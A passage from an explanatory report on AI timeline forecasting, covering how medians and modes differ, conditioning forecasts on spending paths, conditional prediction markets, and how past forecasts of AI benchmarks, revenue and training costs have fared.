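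The most likely year usually comes before the median when a forecaster thinks a long delay is possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 30% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. A reporter who quotes the most likely year in one article and the median in the next can announce a two-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

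Kokotajlo had changed his mind, but by less than this comparison suggested. In April 2025, his median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028, and by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030. That is a shift of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year, as it does in the AI Futures Project's own charts. Starting from the middle of 2027 makes the shift look like three and a half years. The group admitted that it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most-likely year.

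The model's website opened with a date based on Lifland's settings, but several articles attributed the date to Kokotajlo. The date came from a single run with every input at its median value, which can differ from the median result of many runs with varying inputs.

For example, suppose a project has two independent stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so a single run with median inputs gives a total of four. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven. The single run's estimate is too short because it leaves out the chance that at least one stage takes six years.

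### What a forecaster needs to report

These cases suggest seven things that a reader needs to know:

- the condition, including whether the forecast allows for deliberate slowdowns;
- whose expectations the path for spending or compute comes from, and when they formed them;
- how the forecaster defines the milestone and each scenario;
- the date at which the data stop, which may be months before publication;
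- which inputs are measurements and which are somebody's judgement;
- how far the result moves when each input changes;
- whether the figure is a most-likely value, a median, a mean or the result of a single run.

The table applies this list to Karger and colleagues' figure for US growth and to Kokotajlo's August calculation of when an Automated Coder will arrive.

| | Karger and colleagues: 3.5% growth a year in 2045–2049 | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder in about May 2028 |
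|---|---|---|
| Condition | rapid AI progress by 2030 | no deliberate slowdown |
| Path for spending or compute | none given | none; the coding trend continues |
| Definition | detailed lists of capabilities | a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI coders |
| Data stop | October 2025 to February 2026, when people answered | August 2026 |
| Judgement | the forecasts themselves | all three inputs, partly guided by data |
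| Sensitivity | results by group, and the division of variance | a web tool lets readers change the inputs |
| Kind of figure | median of economists' medians | one calculation from three medians |

Karger and colleagues report most of what a reader needs, but they specify AI's capabilities only for 2030, 15 years before the period they forecast, and leave later progress to the respondents. One economist may have assumed that AI stays at its 2030 level, while another may have assumed that it keeps improving until 2050. Some economists also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Because the scenario doesn't specify a common path for investment, readers can't tell how severe these economists assumed the shortages would be.

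Kokotajlo's calculation also doesn't specify a path for spending. It extends the growth in coding uplift, so it assumes that whatever has driven this growth will continue. The AI Futures Project's full model includes compute, but in August its figures were from the previous December. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, had since come to expect higher spending.

The most important judgement is the size of today's uplift. Kokotajlo based his 2x partly on METR's experiment, which found 1.04x to 1.2x (probably too low), a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work in general, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4x. Starting from 4x would shorten his 21-month wait to 13 months, while the 1.2x tried earlier lengthened it to 33. The uplift from an Automated Coder matters much less, since replacing his 20x with the full model's median of 32x lengthens the wait only to 25 months. Measuring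 how much AI helps programmers now would therefore improve this forecast more than refining the estimate for an Automated Coder.

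## Can market expectations be fed into a conditional model?

Market expectations can supply the spending path that both forecasts in that table leave unspecified. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, conditioned their projection on OpenAI's own spending plan. A forecaster can also ask a panel about a model's inputs, such as how fast spending will grow, and run the model on the answers. Or the forecaster can run the model for each scenario and take the scenarios' probabilities from a panel or market.

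Karger and colleagues surveyed economists who gave both the probabilities and the forecasts, so each economist's answers came from one view of the world. Combining the economists' 14% probability of rapid progress with consequences from someone else's model loses that consistency.

### Tournament answers in Epoch AI's model

In May 2023, Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model of when transformative AI will arrive. It estimates how much training compute such AI would need by extrapolating *scaling laws*, the regular decline in a model's errors as its training compute grows. It then uses assumptions about algorithms, hardware and investment to estimate when developers could reach that amount.

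*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced some of these assumptions with answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and forecast catastrophic risks.

Two of the tournament's questions roughly matched inputs to the model. One was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The other was how much more efficiently AI would learn to classify images than AlexNet, a well-known early system. Hadshar converted the answers into yearly growth rates and kept Epoch AI's other inputs, including how much compute transformative AI would need.

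| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91.4% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| **Median arrival of transformative AI** | **2036** | **2065** | **2052** |
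| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The superforecasters' inputs delayed the median by 29 years, and the experts' inputs delayed it by 16. Hadshar found that growth in spending was the biggest cause of the delay, closely followed by algorithmic progress, while the starting cost made very little difference. Over ten years, Epoch AI's growth rates multiply spending by 19 to 660, the superforecasters' by 1.9 to 2.8, and the experts' by 1.7 to 5.9.

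The size of the algorithmic gap is less certain because the post also gives a higher range for Epoch AI's default, 2.2- to 5.6-fold a year. Only 14 to 19 experts answered the relevant questions.

The forecasters' own probabilities for transformative AI were much lower than the model's. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 16%, while the model produced 53% and 65% from their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI by its economic effect, as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters' answers weren't fully coherent either, since they gave the same growth only a 3% chance by 2100.

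One passage in the post gives the model's results for 2070 as 35% and 46% instead. In a companion exercise, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's 2020 model and also got 35% by 2070, so that passage may be a mix-up of the two exercises.

All three arrival dates are now mainly of historical interest. The tournament ended before anyone outside OpenAI knew much about the cost of GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $50 million in August 2022, as Epoch AI estimated, it had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that training costs grew 2.5-fold a year, which is above the top of its 2023 range. The exercise is still useful because it shows that plausible-looking differences in growth rates can move a forecast by decades.

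### Spending and capability affect each other

The tournament's spending forecasts already reflected opinions about AI. Some participants expected developers to cut back because larger training runs wouldn't earn much. Others thought that more valuable AI would attract more money, and one forecast allowed for almost unlimited spending after an AI-driven economic explosion.

The superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, so they had little reason to forecast enormous training budgets. Hadshar's exercise combined their modest spending forecasts with a model that gave transformative AI a 53% chance, and few people would hold both views. If the superforecasters had believed that model, they would probably have expected more spending, and the exercise's median date would have been earlier than 2065.

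A market-based path has the same problem. Spending buys compute, which improves AI systems. Better systems bring in more revenue, which leads companies and their investors to spend more. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

Expectations about future systems also affect spending before those systems exist. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to use 2 GW and 5 GW of its AI chips. Those commitments make sense only if the two developers expect customers to pay for much more AI. A forecaster who uses Amazon's projected spending is therefore using some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's expectations about their own products.

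That spending path would be inconsistent with a model in which AI achieves little. Wachter and Wachter cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Companies might spend $1 trillion a year for a while even if he is right, but they would probably cut back once the revenue failed to appear. A forecaster who combined his estimate with spending that keeps rising until 2031 would have to explain who keeps paying for it.

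In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute affects capability but not the other way round, so OpenAI's spending stays on the planned path whether its systems improve faster or slower than the company expected.

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Lenders force AI companies to cut spending by 10%. Their models then improve less, which reduces the next year's revenue by 4%, and the companies cut spending by another 4%. If each further cut is 40% of the one before, the total is:

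10% + 4% + 1.6% + … = 10% ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7%

A model that includes only the original cut misses two-fifths of the eventual fall.

To make a path consistent, a forecaster can start with the market's estimate, calculate the resulting capability and revenue, and check whether the revenue would support the spending. If it wouldn't, the forecaster adjusts the path and repeats the calculation until revenue and spending agree. An adjusted path is partly the forecaster's own estimate rather than purely the market's.

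Mistaken expectations can also start the feedback. Caballero (2026) models an economy in which overoptimistic investors bid up AI companies' shares and the companies build faster. If they install enough equipment before investors realize their mistake, the economy can settle permanently at a higher level of capital, supported by wealthy owners' extra saving. A fall in share prices wouldn't necessarily undo the boom. But AI chips don't last long. At the 25% yearly replacement rate that Wachter and Wachter assume, less than a third of the equipment would remain after four years if nobody replaced it.

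### How treating them as independent gives the wrong probability

In a forecast of a hypothetical 2030 milestone, current AI methods have a 50% chance of proving promising rather than disappointing. Markets imply a 50% chance that spending will stay high rather than fall. Promising methods and high spending usually go together, because investors fund methods that work.

| Methods | Spending | Actual chance of this combination | Chance if independent | Chance of the milestone |
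|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | High | 45% | 25% | 90% |
| Promising | Low | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Disappointing | High | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Disappointing | Low | 45% | 25% | 0% |

With the actual chances, the probability of the milestone is:

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0 = 42.5%

A forecaster who treats methods and spending as independent gets 32.5%. The estimate is too low because the milestone usually needs both promising methods and plenty of money, and these occur together more often than independence implies. If either one were enough, the same mistake would make the estimate too high.

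A forecaster can easily make this mistake with the total-probability rule. The forecaster runs a model with high spending, leaves the chance of promising methods at 50%, and gets a 50% chance of the milestone. With low spending, the model gives 15%. Weighting these by the market's 50% probability for each spending path gives 32.5%.

Both weights are right, but the conditional forecasts are wrong for this purpose. If spending turns out high, there is a 90% chance that the methods are promising, so the milestone has an 82% chance. If spending turns out low, the milestone has a 3% chance. Weighting 82% and 3% equally gives the correct 42.5%.

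### A fall in spending can be a signal or a restriction

The 3% applies when a forecaster observes that spending has fallen. Companies usually cut spending when AI has disappointed them, so the fall is evidence that the methods are less promising. If something unrelated to the methods forces spending down, such as a legal cap on data centres, the 15% applies, because the cap doesn't change how promising the methods are.

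Statisticians write P(milestone | low spending) for the probability of reaching a milestone when spending is observed to be low, and P(milestone | do(low spending)) for the probability when somebody intervenes to make spending low.

A cap may still carry information, since governments are more likely to restrict AI when it is advancing alarmingly fast. If news of a cap raised the chance of promising methods from 50% to 80%, the chance of reaching the milestone under low spending would be 24%. A forecaster who treated this cap like an ordinary cut in spending would be wrong by a factor of eight.

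The same distinction applies to the large American data centres planned for 2028 that still need permits. The 15% is the better guide if spending falls because permits are late, and the 3% is better if companies cut their plans because customers won't pay for AI. If fund managers are surveyed only on whether they expect a cut, their answers can't distinguish the two cases.

Whitfill and colleagues impose slower compute growth on their model, where it has no bearing on how good the underlying methods are. If compute growth actually slowed because AI had disappointed investors, milestones would probably arrive later than their model predicts.

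### Prediction markets on conditional questions

In a prediction market, traders can bet directly on whether a milestone will arrive if spending falls. The organiser opens a contract that pays $1 if the milestone arrives, but cancels all trades and returns the money if spending doesn't fall. The price then reflects the chance of the milestone given that spending falls.

Hanson's *Conditional Markets* shows another way to get this number. One contract pays $1 if spending falls, and another pays $1 if spending falls *and* the milestone arrives. With the invented probabilities above, and ignoring interest and risk premiums, they would cost 50 cents and 1.5 cents. Dividing 1.5 by 50 gives 3%.

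Such markets let people profit from knowing how two events are connected, even if they disagree about the right model. The same traders also produce both the scenario probabilities and the conditional forecasts, so the two are more likely to be consistent. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using conditional markets to choose policies, a system he calls *futarchy*.

The main objection is that prices in these markets reflect what traders would expect on learning that a condition holds, rather than the effect of imposing it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to dismiss Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin Musk. If she dismissed him, they would take the rumour more seriously and expect her to damage Tesla in other ways. They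 could therefore expect a lower share price if Musk is dismissed, even though they think the change of chief executive would itself help Tesla.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an earlier post by Anders_H, compares this to confounding in medical studies, where a common cause makes two things look causally related. In the AI example, the common cause is the quality of the methods. A government studying the effect of a spending cap would see a price of 3 cents and conclude that the cap would almost rule out the milestone, when the true probability under the cap would be 15%.

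Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem, according to Dynomight. Suppose an organiser runs markets on whether each of two coins will land heads, then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A trader who expects others to discover which kind B is should pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads. If B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

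A commenter on the post replied that this reasoning weakens when a trader's own bid might cause the flip. Prices for options that nobody is likely to choose could then be misleading while the best option still has the highest price.

Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, accepts that the problem exists but thinks it is usually rare, arising only when the people who decide know something that market prices don't reflect. He recommends letting those people trade, announcing exactly when they will decide, and randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise be accepted. The random rejections would show what happens without a change, whatever the decision-makers know, but they wouldn't fix the estimate of what happens with one.

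These remedies suit a single board decision better than the course of AI spending. Executives set capex using private information about orders and unreleased models, and they revise their plans every quarter. No company is likely to cancel a $100 billion budget at random to make a market price more informative. Traders would also have to leave money for years in a contract that the organiser might cancel.

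For an unconditional forecast, however, the confounding is not a problem. The total-probability rule uses the probabilities that apply when spending turns out low or high (3% and 82%), and a well-functioning conditional market provides them. Dynomight also wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat their prices like observational statistics and don't assume they show cause and effect.

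### Converting a no-slowdown forecast into a market price

The AI Futures Project now assumes no deliberate slowdown in its forecasts, while an ordinary market price for the same milestone reflects the chance of one. A 50% forecast and a contract price of 34 cents can therefore be consistent with the same view of the technology, as in the earlier example of a panelist who gave a slowdown a 40% chance.

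To convert the forecast, a reader needs the chance of a slowdown, s, and the chance that the milestone would still arrive in time if one happened, D. If F is the forecast without a slowdown, then:

P = F × (1 − s) + D × s

With the panelist's figures (F = 50%, s = 40% and D = 10%), P is 34%. Converting P to a price requires adjusting for the risk premium. If a dollar is worth half as much to people after the milestone, the price is 20 cents, before interest.

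If AI instead causes mass unemployment and a dollar is worth twice as much, the price is 51 cents. Traders would then appear to agree with the 50% forecast, but only because the slowdown and the risk premium happened to cancel out.

To convert a price into a no-slowdown forecast, the reader reverses these steps. Removing the risk premium from the 20-cent price gives 34%. Removing the slowdown gives:

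F = (P − D × s) ÷ (1 − s) = (0.34 − 0.10 × 0.40) ÷ 0.60 = 50%

The milestone, deadline and rules for judging the result also have to match, which is often harder than the arithmetic.

This conversion assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. Governments and companies have more reason to slow down when progress is fast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI would reach the milestone in time if nobody intervened. The chance of a slowdown is 60% in that case and 20% otherwise, which still averages 40%. Suppose also that a slowdown leaves fast-moving AI with a 20% chance of reaching the milestone in time. Then:

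P = 0.50 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 26%

The overall chance is eight points lower than before, although the average risk of a slowdown is the same.

A conditional market that cancelled all trades if a slowdown happened would show a lower probability than the original 50%. In this example, nobody slows development in 60% of all cases, and the milestone arrives without a slowdown in 20% of all cases, so the market would show 20 ÷ 60 = 33%. The figure is lower because the absence of a slowdown would be a sign that AI hadn't advanced fast enough to alarm anyone. The AI Futures Project's condition is more naturally read as an imposed one, in which developers go at full speed however alarming the results.

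The adjustment can be modest over a short period. Lifland and colleagues, for example, give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top human experts before 2028. A reader who thinks a slowdown is 20% likely, and that it would leave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone in time, would lower that range to 30–54%. The range would be lower still if the reader thinks fast progress would make a slowdown more likely.

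## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Some of the many shorter-term predictions made about AI since 2020, on subjects from test scores to the cost of training a model, have now come due. Most of the errors were underestimates of how fast spending and capability would grow. It is too early to check forecasts for the end of 2027 or the many panel forecasts that put general AI years or decades away.

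### How to score a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If they give a 70% chance to another event that doesn't happen, they score 0.7² = 0.49. Their average is 0.25, the same as if they had answered 50% both times.

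Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, since easier questions produce better scores. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121 (lower is better) on the questions in ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting test.

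For a quantity such as yearly spending, a forecaster can give an 80% interval, a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the answer. Over many questions, about 80% of the answers should fall inside their intervals. If only 50% do, the forecaster was overconfident. But a forecaster can reach 80% with useless intervals, for example by making four out of every five absurdly wide and the fifth absurdly narrow.

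### What if the condition never came true?

A conditional projection is harder to score because it isn't tested if its condition fails. No assumed path ever comes true exactly, so a forecaster could excuse almost any miss by saying the condition wasn't met.

The remedy is to keep the model as it was and rerun it on the inputs that actually occurred. Suppose a forecaster assumes that training compute will grow tenfold and that each tenfold increase adds 20 points to a capability index. They forecast a gain of 20 points. Compute then grows twentyfold and the index gains 30. With twentyfold growth, the old model gives 20 × log₁₀(20) = 26 points, so the ten-point miss has two parts:

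- **Path error:** 26 − 20 = 6 points, because compute grew faster than the forecaster assumed.
- **Model error:** 30 − 26 = 4 points, because the extra compute brought more capability than the model implied.

If the index had gained only 20 points, the original forecast would have looked perfect. But the rerun would show that the path was six points too low and the model six points too high, and that these errors cancelled out by chance.

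A rerun needs good data on the inputs, and Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. A rerun can also misattribute errors. If AI turns out to be unexpectedly useful, companies may spend more on it, and the extra spending will show up as path error even though the original surprise was about capability.

### How far analysts had to raise their spending estimates

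In August 2026, Barron's examined more than a decade of analysts' capex forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (republished in Mint, 2026). Consensus estimates for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade.

Alphabet's estimate rose most, from $82 billion to $301 billion, or 266%. Oracle's rose 262%, Meta's 162%, Amazon's 147% and Microsoft's 78%. The 183% figure is a simple average of these five increases, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon even though it spends far less.

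These figures show how far analysts have revised their estimates. The errors in those estimates can't be measured yet, because the companies haven't finished spending the money. If the companies cut back in 2027, some of the early estimates will turn out to be more accurate than they now appear. The revisions also accumulate over the whole life of an estimate, so they don't show how wrong analysts are one year ahead. Over a shorter period, analysts raised their estimate of the largest spenders' total investment in 2026 by 50%, from $520 billion that January to $781 billion after the October results.

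Companies' own guidance was also too low. In July, Alphabet raised its maximum planned spending for 2026 from $190 billion to $205 billion, and its shares fell 7% the next day.

The consensus usually starts too low, so a forecaster can adjust it upwards, but the record doesn't show by how much. Adding the usual 33% to the first estimates for 2027 would have left most of the gap open. Adding 183% to today's estimates for 2028 would assume that analysts have learned nothing from their earlier underestimates, and in the third quarter of 2026 three of the hyperscalers spent less than analysts expected.

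An error of this size in the assumed compute path may shift a capability forecast by only a few months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if research compute turned out 2.8 times as large as assumed, the time horizon would eventually be about 2.5 times as long. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the original forecast would have predicted each length about five months too late. The forecast would be off by much more if it had also underestimated compute growth in later years, because that error gets bigger every year.

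### Forecasts of training costs

XPT participants made that second kind of mistake. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million, although GPT-4 had probably already cost about $50 million in 2022.

If costs had then grown 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI later estimated, the largest run would have cost about $420 million by the end of 2024. This figure is an extrapolation, but it is 12 times the superforecasters' median and seven times the experts'.

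Hadshar lists the participants' reasons for their low figures. Some teams wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that the growth trend couldn't last much longer. Others expected competition between rich developers to push spending up, and they had the better argument.

Cotra's 2020 assumption of $1 billion for 2025 was much closer, since the same extrapolation reaches about $1 billion at the end of that year. Hadshar found it striking that the tournament's forecasts were already inaccurate by 2023, even though participants made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

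Hadshar's exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, described in the previous section, is close to a rerun. Training costs grew faster than in either Epoch AI's inputs or the superforecasters', so most of the 29-year delay that the superforecasters' answers caused looks like path error. But the exercise can't test the model's assumption about how much compute transformative AI needs, and nobody can test that until such AI exists.

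### Forecasts of test scores before 2025

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, hired professional superforecasters to predict AI scores on tests that included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual scores fell in what he called "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus community and Steinhardt were best calibrated, and that the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports that the forecasters underestimated progress, but it says that experts underestimated it even more.

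The same review mentions AI Impacts' mid-2022 survey, taken a few months before ChatGPT came out. The researchers surveyed expected it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay.

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results:

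| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, a 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and an 8.6% forecast has 0.84, so both groups did poorly.

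Across all the subjects in the tournament, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The participants didn't always underestimate new technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

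The individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suit simple rules. AI scores don't change slowly, so the result may not apply to them in the same way.

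LEAP, the institute's newer panel, has continued the pattern. In an earlier wave, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The top score was already 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, described earlier, hasn't resolved but already looks too low.

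### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so only some respondents knew about it when they answered (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). Most of the 421 respondents were recruited through X and a newsletter. The group had unusually high expectations, with half expecting AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

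Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasters' answers with what happened. About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
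| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and much better than those from 2021 and 2022. On average, respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome 77% of the time, but on the revenue question more than two in five missed. The OSWorld outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, so the reported share of intervals that contained it may be based on the old value.

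The median revenue forecast was about $14 billion too low, partly because the survey's starting figure was outdated. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the updated starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

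The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI raised its ratings for cyberattacks (median forecast 60%), chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (30%), and AI acting autonomously (65%). The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The other three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to say much about the respondents.

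### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too high. Both the survey's respondents and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so only about a fifth of the predicted gain had happened. Some respondents had reasonably argued that scores rise quickly once a test is half solved, and that AI companies were training their models specifically to do well on this one. But the models Epoch AI tested had solved only 87% of the problems between them, so a forecast of 88% required a single model to solve about as many problems as all of them combined.

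Epoch AI's analyst made a similar mistake in his own forecast. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3, which had suddenly raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. Other respondents also overreacted, though less. Their median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards.

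Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom that AI's benchmark scores improve quickly while its usefulness lags behind.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, the group calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario, so 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

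That figure depends on how the group combined its grades. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, where growth was mostly on pace. The group thought that counting every prediction equally gave compute too much weight, so it averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. This choice is defensible because most of the group's uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can do, but the group made it while grading its own predictions.

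The parts vary a lot:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's model in which AI progressed as fast as in the scenario. Compared with the curve that the project had originally published, which contained an error, the pace was only 0.66.
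- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because the team now thinks the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than it had assumed. The grade compares a new estimate with an old one, so it says little about how fast the speed-up grew.

Compute grew about as fast as the scenario assumed while capability lagged, so the error seems to lie in the model rather than in the compute path. However, Dean's compute forecast included a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, and expected it to finish by early 2026. The AI Futures Project's best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. If the larger run never happened, some of the slow progress came from an error in the compute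 path that a total for all compute would not show.

If reality kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. By the same arithmetic, the takeoff would begin between about March and October 2027. This arithmetic assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful when the scenario is about acceleration.

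### The model that was too slow

The project's quantitative model then erred in the other direction. In August 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, it put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up below 4%, but Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of that size from METR's report in November. They now estimate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they judged overall progress slower than in the scenario.

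A 4% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.92. Anyone who makes 25 independent forecasts at 4% should expect one of them to come true, so a single miss proves little. But this miss was on the model's central quantity, which is how much AI speeds up AI research.

The 1.7 is also an uncertain estimate, and if the true figure is 1.3, the miss was much smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so the miss looks more like model error than path error, although extra compute for experiments could explain some of it.

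The authors' revisions are another way to judge their record. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved later during 2025. The *Q1 2026 timelines update* then moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. The November update moved the group's forecasts earlier again. Three moves in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way, so these three within a year are only a hint that the group was reacting too slowly. The August change is also hard to interpret, because the authors had agreed to exclude deliberate slowdowns.

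### How much can anyone learn from this record?

These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than they seem to, because one development can affect many results. When reasoning models appeared, for example, scores rose on many benchmarks at once. In the XPT, superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the four events were independent, the chance of all of them happening was about 1 in 32,000, and the superforecasters would have to have been badly wrong. If one common cause drove all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. That is still a poor result, but it counts as one surprise rather than four. Similarly, more than a hundred survey respondents gave an interval for revenue, but all of those intervals were tested against the same revenue figure.

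Long-range forecasts have hardly been tested. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Even on ForecastBench, most of the resolved questions are those with the shortest deadlines, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

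Accurate short-run forecasters may not be much better at long-run forecasts, since people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree completely about what those scores mean. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks of the next century. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later.

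Benchmarks also become less useful for judging forecasts once the best models score close to the maximum. Even a forecaster who badly underestimated progress can then miss by only a few points, and organisers replace the test with a harder one that has no past scores. The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to become harder to measure as models improve, which would deprive forecasters of one of their best data series.

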